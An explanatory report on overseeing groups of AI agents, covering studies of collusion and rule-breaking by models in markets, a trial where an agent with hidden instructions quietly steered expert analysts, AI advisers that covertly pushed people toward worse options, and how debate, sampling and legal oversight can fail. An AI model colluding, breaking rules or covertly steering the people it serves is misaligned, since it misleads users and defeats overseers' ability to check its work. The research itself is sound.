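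Models also differ in how they respond to the same rule. In the market, the ban reduced collusion between two Grok-4 Fast agents, but two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave 12 models an environmental rule that required certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across all versions of the rule, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

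The rule's wording explained much of the rest. When the rule was a command and mentioned no penalty, 10 of the 12 models always complied. When it only stated that a regulation existed, compliance ranged from 19% to 100%. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the command came with a statement that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, though five models still always complied. This result fits the deterrence condition, because the fine only equalled the saving and so could deter a calculating buyer only if detection was certain. Mentioning a weak penalty may be worse than mentioning none, because it prompts the model to weigh the expected fine against the saving. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had already found that apparently harmless changes to the wording of instructions could increase collusion in pricing.

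Where an agent finds a rule can also affect how often it follows the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models the same rules, either directly from the user or in a document in the working environment. gpt-oss-120b broke 12.9% of the rules from the user and 64.9% of those in documents. The gap between the two conditions was 45 to 64 percentage points for six models and about 5 points or less for the other six. A group whose rules are in a shared handbook may therefore not get the results that POLIS obtained with rules in the prompt.

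Enforcing rules with software gates, which can block an agent's actions, does not always help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested gates on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), by contrast, gates made agents safer and helped them complete a larger share of tasks, because the blocked actions would have done damage that made the task impossible to finish. A gate can add little if agents would have followed the rules anyway or if it checks the wrong thing.

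A clear command is probably enough when an agent gives up little by obeying and can recognise a violation. When breaking the rule would serve the agent's own goal, the group needs to enforce it with penalties larger than the gain. The group should also keep the written rule, because agents that understand it will attempt fewer violations for the software to catch.

### Changing the result without forbidding anything

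Designers can also change what agents can do, the order in which they act, and what they can see. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, tested such rules in a market with four buyers and four sellers. The buyers valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades. Four models traded under five sets of rules, with the same values, costs and goals each time.

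| Rules of exchange | Share of possible gain | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Agents arrive in random order and accept or post public offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each exchange one offer | 56.4% | 1.91 |

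The first two rows have almost the same number of trades but very different gains. Two trades between the right agents produce 115 of the possible 120, so some of the wrong agents must have traded in the second market. With sealed prices, the agents only had to state what they would accept, and the program matched them. The random pairs traded at reasonable prices, but each agent could deal with only one other agent, so many good trades never happened.

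The rules also affected which side gained more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gain when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices made such generous offers that most of the gain went to the other side. Total gains were almost the same in the two markets, so a designer who looked only at totals would miss this difference.

The best rules depended partly on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain with sealed prices, 81.0% in random pairs and only 35.2% when agents arrived in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% when agents arrived in random order but only 33.2% in random pairs. Each figure comes from ten small markets, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

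Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, found similar reversals with penalties. Three agents had to raise a common sum, and a rule determined which of them dropped out if they fell short. Changing only that rule moved the average share of agents lost by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for four of the other six models. With GPT-5.1, the group eliminated the agent that stood to lose in 81% of games when the rule named that agent, but in only 22% when a rule with the same consequences named no one.

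Ruan and Zhang plan to run most of their experiment on one model and repeat part of it on another. An open economy would contain many models, in proportions that nobody controls, so a constitution that works in the experiment would also need to be tested on mixed populations of models before anyone relied on it.

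## How people check what a group of agents produces

Software can keep agents within their rules, but somebody still has to judge whether their results are right. Often a person does this by approving a recommendation at the end, which is a weak check if that person would also have approved the opposite recommendation. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial on this problem. Fifty professional analysts each worked with an agent that favoured one of two reasonable options at every decision. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

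### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The analysts specialised in causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what effect something has had. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Its board had to decide whether to extend an advisory service to every farm or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the decisions:

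| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

The choice of method alone can reverse the recommendation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%. In a hypothetical case, enrolled farms go from 100 to 108 units per hectare, while similar farms outside the programme go from 98 to 104. Comparing the final levels gives enrolled farms an advantage of 3.8%, which meets the board's target. The difference-in-differences method compares the changes, 8 units against 6, and gives an effect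 of about 2%, which falls short.

The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for the option a coin flip had assigned it, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option. If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have chosen its assigned option half the time. On the first four decisions they chose it 86% of the time, so switching the agent from one option to the other raised the share of analysts who chose the new option by 72 percentage points.

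The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, an effect of 17 points that could be chance. But its four earlier leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent may therefore be able to influence a conclusion through the measure and the method, without arguing for it.

This influence was hardly visible afterwards. When the analysts justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, nobody suspected that the agent had been assigned a position. On 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. When they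 already had a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time.

The agent was still useful. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence would probably make more mistakes.

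### What a signature is worth

Someone who signs off on a group's recommendation is often in a weaker position than these analysts, who had the data and made each choice themselves. The agents may choose the measure and the method long before a person sees a draft. The person can then sincerely approve the recommendation, and explain it well, without having considered any alternative. As KIberblick points out, a review that looks only for errors won't find this kind of influence, because neither the chosen option nor the alternative is an error.

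Each analyst worked with only one agent, so the trial can't show how people respond to a group. A group might make the alternatives obvious if its agents disagreed, but might be more persuasive than a single agent if they agreed. Copies of one model probably would agree. An agent with no assigned leaning chose the same five options in 91% of runs. At that rate, three copies working separately would all choose those options about 75% of the time, and a person could easily mistake this for three independent opinions. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of a false consensus if many teams use the same model.

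The effect may also be larger or smaller in ordinary work. The agent had instructions to take a side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. More experienced people might resist the agent more, though IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced its influence.

Following an honest adviser may do no harm when both options are defensible, but people also follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with AI advisers, some of which secretly aimed to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between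 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision.

KIberblick recommends that people write down their own view before they see the agent's, but this remedy failed in a trial with 48 physicians that Neely (2026) describes in *A human in the loop is not a control*. An AI system helped the physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. One physician in eight mentioned the decline unprompted, and 37.5% acknowledged it when asked directly. In the last stage, those who had formed their own view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial tested one diagnostic task and a very abrupt failure, so the remedy may work elsewhere, but that is not a safe assumption.

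### What each kind of check can find

People can check a recommendation in better ways than reading it and judging whether it sounds right. The table begins with the check that relies least on the reader's judgment.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Invalid steps in a proof | A formal statement that means something else |
| Rerunning code | Numbers that the code does not produce | A poor choice of method, or false data |
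| Physical replication | False data and effects peculiar to one laboratory | Flaws that both experiments share |
| Reading a record of reasons | Weak arguments, ignored objections, actions outside the group's mandate | Anything nobody wrote down |

A proof checker reduces the human task the most. For the Fermat proof, people had to check that one line and the definitions it used had the intended meaning, and could leave millions of lines to Lean. Even one line needs care, because a formula that looks familiar can mean something unexpected. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, an agent can prove any conclusion from them, and the checker will accept it. People can catch such mistakes by testing the definitions on known cases, such as checking that a definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 9.

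Rerunning code can check many kinds of research, and several papers in the agents' own journal turned out to be broken once somebody looked at the programs. But a rerun repeats the author's choices. Nesta, a British innovation charity, had an agent repeat statistical analyses many times. When the agent used the programming language R, it always estimated effects for individuals, and when it used Python, it estimated them for the whole population. Its choice followed the most popular software in each language instead of the research question.

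In another of Nesta's tests, a difference-in-differences analysis, the modelling choices changed the main estimate by up to 100%. The human team that did the original analysis had concluded that the data violated the model's core assumptions, but no run of the agent reached that conclusion. A person who reran any of the agent's programs would have got the same number without learning whether the method was suitable.

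People can require an agent to run the alternatives to the methods it chose, since running it again would mostly repeat its choices. The farming analysis had four methodological decisions with two options each, and agents can run all 16 combinations with little effort. If 15 support extending the service, the choice of method hardly matters, but if eight do, whoever signs the recommendation knows that they have a real decision to make. This check wouldn't have helped with Nesta's violated assumptions, which require someone who knows when the whole method is unsuitable.

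Physical replication can catch false data because the second laboratory collects its own. It checks more than rerunning code does, but the result is less conclusive. Suppose half of a group's claims are true, and a replication detects an effect 80% of the time when the claim is true and 5% of the time when it is false. A claim that replicates is then about 94% likely to be true, and one that fails still has a 17% chance of being true. These figures assume that the experiments don't share a flaw. If the second laboratory copies a protocol that lets the room lights affect the signal, it may get the same wrong result. Replication is also slow, so people have to choose which claims to replicate.

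When agents make a judgment call, a record of their reasons is often all that people have to check. It can show that the agents ignored an objection or exceeded their mandate, and a minority report may point to an option the reader hadn't considered. But the analysts in the trial wrote plausible reasons that left out the agent's influence. Models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so their records may omit what decided the matter. A record is more useful if it includes facts that software can log, such as which options an agent considered, who proposed them, and when a person first took a position.

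These checks usually happen after the work is done. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, also describes people monitoring agents while they work and steering them beforehand by setting their task, constraints and permissions. Monitoring is useful only if people can understand what the agents are doing and intervene in time. When hundreds of agents work at once, nobody can read all their messages, so a limit set beforehand, like the mayor's control over the credit pool in Research City, may be more practical.

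How well people check an agent's work also depends on their own knowledge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and accepted that they would finish less. A manager who measures only completed work would therefore reward people who are more likely to produce invalid solutions.

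### How many outputs to check

A group may produce thousands of reports, so people can check only a sample. If a fraction $q$ of the outputs is defective, the chance that $n$ random checks miss every defect is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 2% of outputs are defective, a sample of 100 will contain no defective outputs 13% of the time, and a sample of 150 will contain none 5% of the time. To keep that risk at 5%, people need to check roughly $3/q$ outputs, where $q$ is the fraction that are defective. That is about 300 checks if 1% are defective and 3,000 if 0.1% are. The number is nearly the same whether the group produced ten thousand outputs or a million, as long as the total is much larger than the sample.

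Sampling shows how common defects are but removes few of them. If 200 of 10,000 reports are defective, a sample of 150 will contain three of them on average, leaving 197 in circulation. This may be acceptable for routine summaries. For outputs that could injure someone, people have to check every one or use a stronger automatic check.

The formula also assumes that the reader notices every defect in what they check. If they notice only half, 150 checks will miss every defect 22% of the time, and it takes about 300 to bring that back to 5%. Noticing every defect instead of half of them therefore halves the number of checks needed. It is worse if the reader makes the same mistakes as the agents, because no number of checks will then expose those mistakes.

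How people draw the sample matters as well. Suppose 50 projects produce 50 reports each, and every report from one project is defective because its agents shared a faulty dataset, so 2% of all reports are defective. Someone who picks 150 reports at random from the whole collection will almost certainly find a defect, but someone who reads all 150 reports from three randomly chosen projects will miss the faulty project 94% of the time. The agents also shouldn't choose the sample or know in advance which reports are in it.

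### Debate before a human judge

Some answers are too technical for a person to check directly. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a procedure called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person only needs to follow the criticism. The procedure works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

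Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser that argues for one answer. They assign the adviser the right answer about half the time, so always believing the adviser is no better than guessing. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar questions about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after hearing the debate or the adviser.

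| Study | With debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate mainly helped judges who were already right to keep their answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. When a wrong adviser contradicted a correct judge, the judge switched about half the time, despite being able to ask questions. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was only 4.7 points, which could be chance.

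In Carro and colleagues' study, debate made the judges more accurate but left them far from reliable. Their score rose 16 points to 57.6%, which, with only about 90 people, is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The gain looks larger than it is because the judges started below 50%, partly as a result of the researchers arranging for about half of them to hold a false belief about the general topic.

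Using several judges improved accuracy. Groups of people who read the debate and voted without discussing it were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when the votes of more confident judges counted for more. In groups that talked after the debate, accuracy stayed at about 62 to 63%. Among judges in the ordinary debates or the discussion groups, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. An organisation could therefore accept confident verdicts on minor matters and send all others to an expert.

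A model can't simply replace the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

These comparisons also leave out the most common alternative, trusting a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

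Debate is only worth using if it gives better results than accepting the model's answer. If a group of agents is right 95% of the time on a type of question, having a judge who is right 70% of the time decide every answer would make the results worse. Debate makes more sense when there is already reason to doubt the answer, such as a split vote among the agents or a failed test. It could also help with judgment calls that have no right answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option, which would at least have shown the analysts the case for the options they rejected.

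### What scientists want to check themselves

In November 2026, the non-profit AI research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. The scientists were happy to give agents time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. Several said they checked AI-generated answers against the original publications instead of relying on summaries. They worried about subtle mistakes in confident answers and tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

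Ai2 groups scientists' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Some of these require checks on how an agent worked, separate from checks on whether its answer is correct. A scientist may need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and whether it opened confidential files without permission. For example, an agent could reach the right conclusion from patient records it had no right to read. A log of the files it opened would show this, but rerunning its code would not.

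Omitted sources are harder to find. Ai2 proposes testing agents in advance with benchmarks that would measure whether their literature reviews overlook contradictory evidence. Scientists would help decide what the benchmarks test.

Seventeen people drawn from a network of earlier survey participants can't represent scientists in general. The interviews also record what these people want to do, which may differ from what they do under a deadline. Before Anthropic's trial, the analysts might likewise have said that they would question an agent's method.

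Some interviewees wondered whether scientists would keep the skills needed for checking. One early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning techniques they hoped to teach. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more generally that long use of automation weakens the critical thinking overseers need, and that current agents give overseers little help. They want developers to design for the overseer's needs as carefully as for the agent's abilities. An organisation could have its reviewers do some analyses without an agent, to stay in practice and to see whether they make the same choices as the agent.

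### Legal duties of human oversight

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act sets out what human oversight of high-risk AI systems requires. Such systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

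- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

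A stop button and a power to override can formally meet much of this list, but they help only if the overseer knows when to use them. Most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not report that their system had got worse, even when asked directly. Before release, a provider could test whether overseers notice errors by planting known ones in the system's output and measuring how many they catch. For a group of agents, the test should include errors that several agents endorse, because agreement may make people less suspicious.

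These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline of 2 August for most high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadline as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit. The deadline for high-risk AI built into products is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin.

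The requirements of the EU AI Act depend mainly on how a system is used, not on how many agents it contains. Article 14 will require human oversight of a group of agents that ranks job applicants. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so this requirement will not apply to a group that only proves theorems.
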